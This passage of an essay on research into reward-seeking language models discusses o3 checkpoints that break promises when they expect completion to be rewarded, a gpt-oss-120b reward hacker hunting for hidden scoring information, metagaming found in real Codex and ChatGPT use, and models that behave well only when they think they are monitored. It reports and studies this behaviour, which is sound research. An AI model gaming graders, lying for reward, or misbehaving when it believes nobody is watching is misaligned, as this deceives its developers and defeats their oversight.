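If the late checkpoint does act on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, it might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or it might want approval because a low score would lead to training that changed its goals. In both cases it breaks the promise when it thinks completion earns reward and keeps it when it thinks honesty does, so the grader gap is the same. Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward-seeking to include both motives.

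A model could also treat the grader as evidence of what OpenAI wants. OpenAI runs the grader in these documents, so a model might consider its scores a better guide than an invented speech by an executive. The opposing authority makes this less likely, especially when the documents explicitly state that the leadership demands honesty, but doesn't rule it out. The method also compares the grader with only three other parties. Something the researchers didn't test, such as OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, could have more influence than any of them.

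The researchers who built the toy environment have debated o3's motive with readers. One commenter thought that only a model that cared about reward on the current task would take such obvious bait. A model with a secret long-term goal would have every reason to avoid it, because following the hint would show the developers that something was wrong. One of the researchers replied that this checkpoint had never been penalised in training for looking misaligned, and that it could have reasoned, probably correctly, that nobody would retrain it from scratch over an odd number. The researcher doubts that this model was secretly pursuing a long-term goal, but thinks its reasoning was too convoluted to establish what it wanted.

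The dependence standard suggests testing this by removing the further effects of a reward and seeing whether the model still seeks it. Documents could do this too. One copy of the model could read that developers use the grader's scores to change the model's parameters, and another that they record the scores but never use them. A model that valued the scores themselves would seek them in both cases, while a model protecting some other goal would seek them only in the first. This would work only if the model believed the documents, and o3's tendency to see bluffs in the toy environment is a reason to check that it did.

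### When nobody is grading

A developer who finds a large grader gap still has to predict what the model will do for a customer whose code has no tests. If the model knows that there is no grader to satisfy, its interest in approval gives it no reason to prefer one answer to another, so its behaviour will depend on its habits and any other goals it has. It might still write good code because it has practised doing so. But Højmark and colleagues point out that nothing ties its behaviour to what its developers intended any more. A model that sought approval only to protect another goal would be free to pursue that goal instead.

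However, the model first has to realise that nobody is grading it, and models don't seem to be good at this. Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked for metagaming in real use. They confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations sampled from OpenAI's internal use of its coding tool, Codex, and in about 0.03% of the model's replies sampled from ChatGPT. The model showed no awareness that it was in real use in any of the confirmed cases.

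Højmark and colleagues asked the gpt-oss-120b reward hacker simple questions about what users prefer, in a chat with no files, tools or tests. Its reply was unusable in 23 of 96 cases because it was trying to look up the answer in a code repository, on the web or in hidden instructions, none of which it had. Training had taught it to look for information about how it would be scored, and it kept looking when there was none to find.

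A model can also mistakenly think that nobody is monitoring it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a model that behaves well only because it thinks someone is. If it worked for a customer with strict rules about storing data, it might conclude that nobody was recording its actions and start to misbehave, even if the monitoring was still on.

None of the document sets describes a world without graders, so these experiments don't measure what o3 would do in one. In the promise-breaking task, the late checkpoint usually broke its promise, but it mostly stopped when it had reason to think that honesty earned reward. Without a grader, it would lose that reason and might go back to breaking promises. But it may have been breaking them only because it expected a reward for finishing the task, in which case it would also lose its reason to lie. An experiment using documents in which all grading ends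 when a model is released could show which happens.
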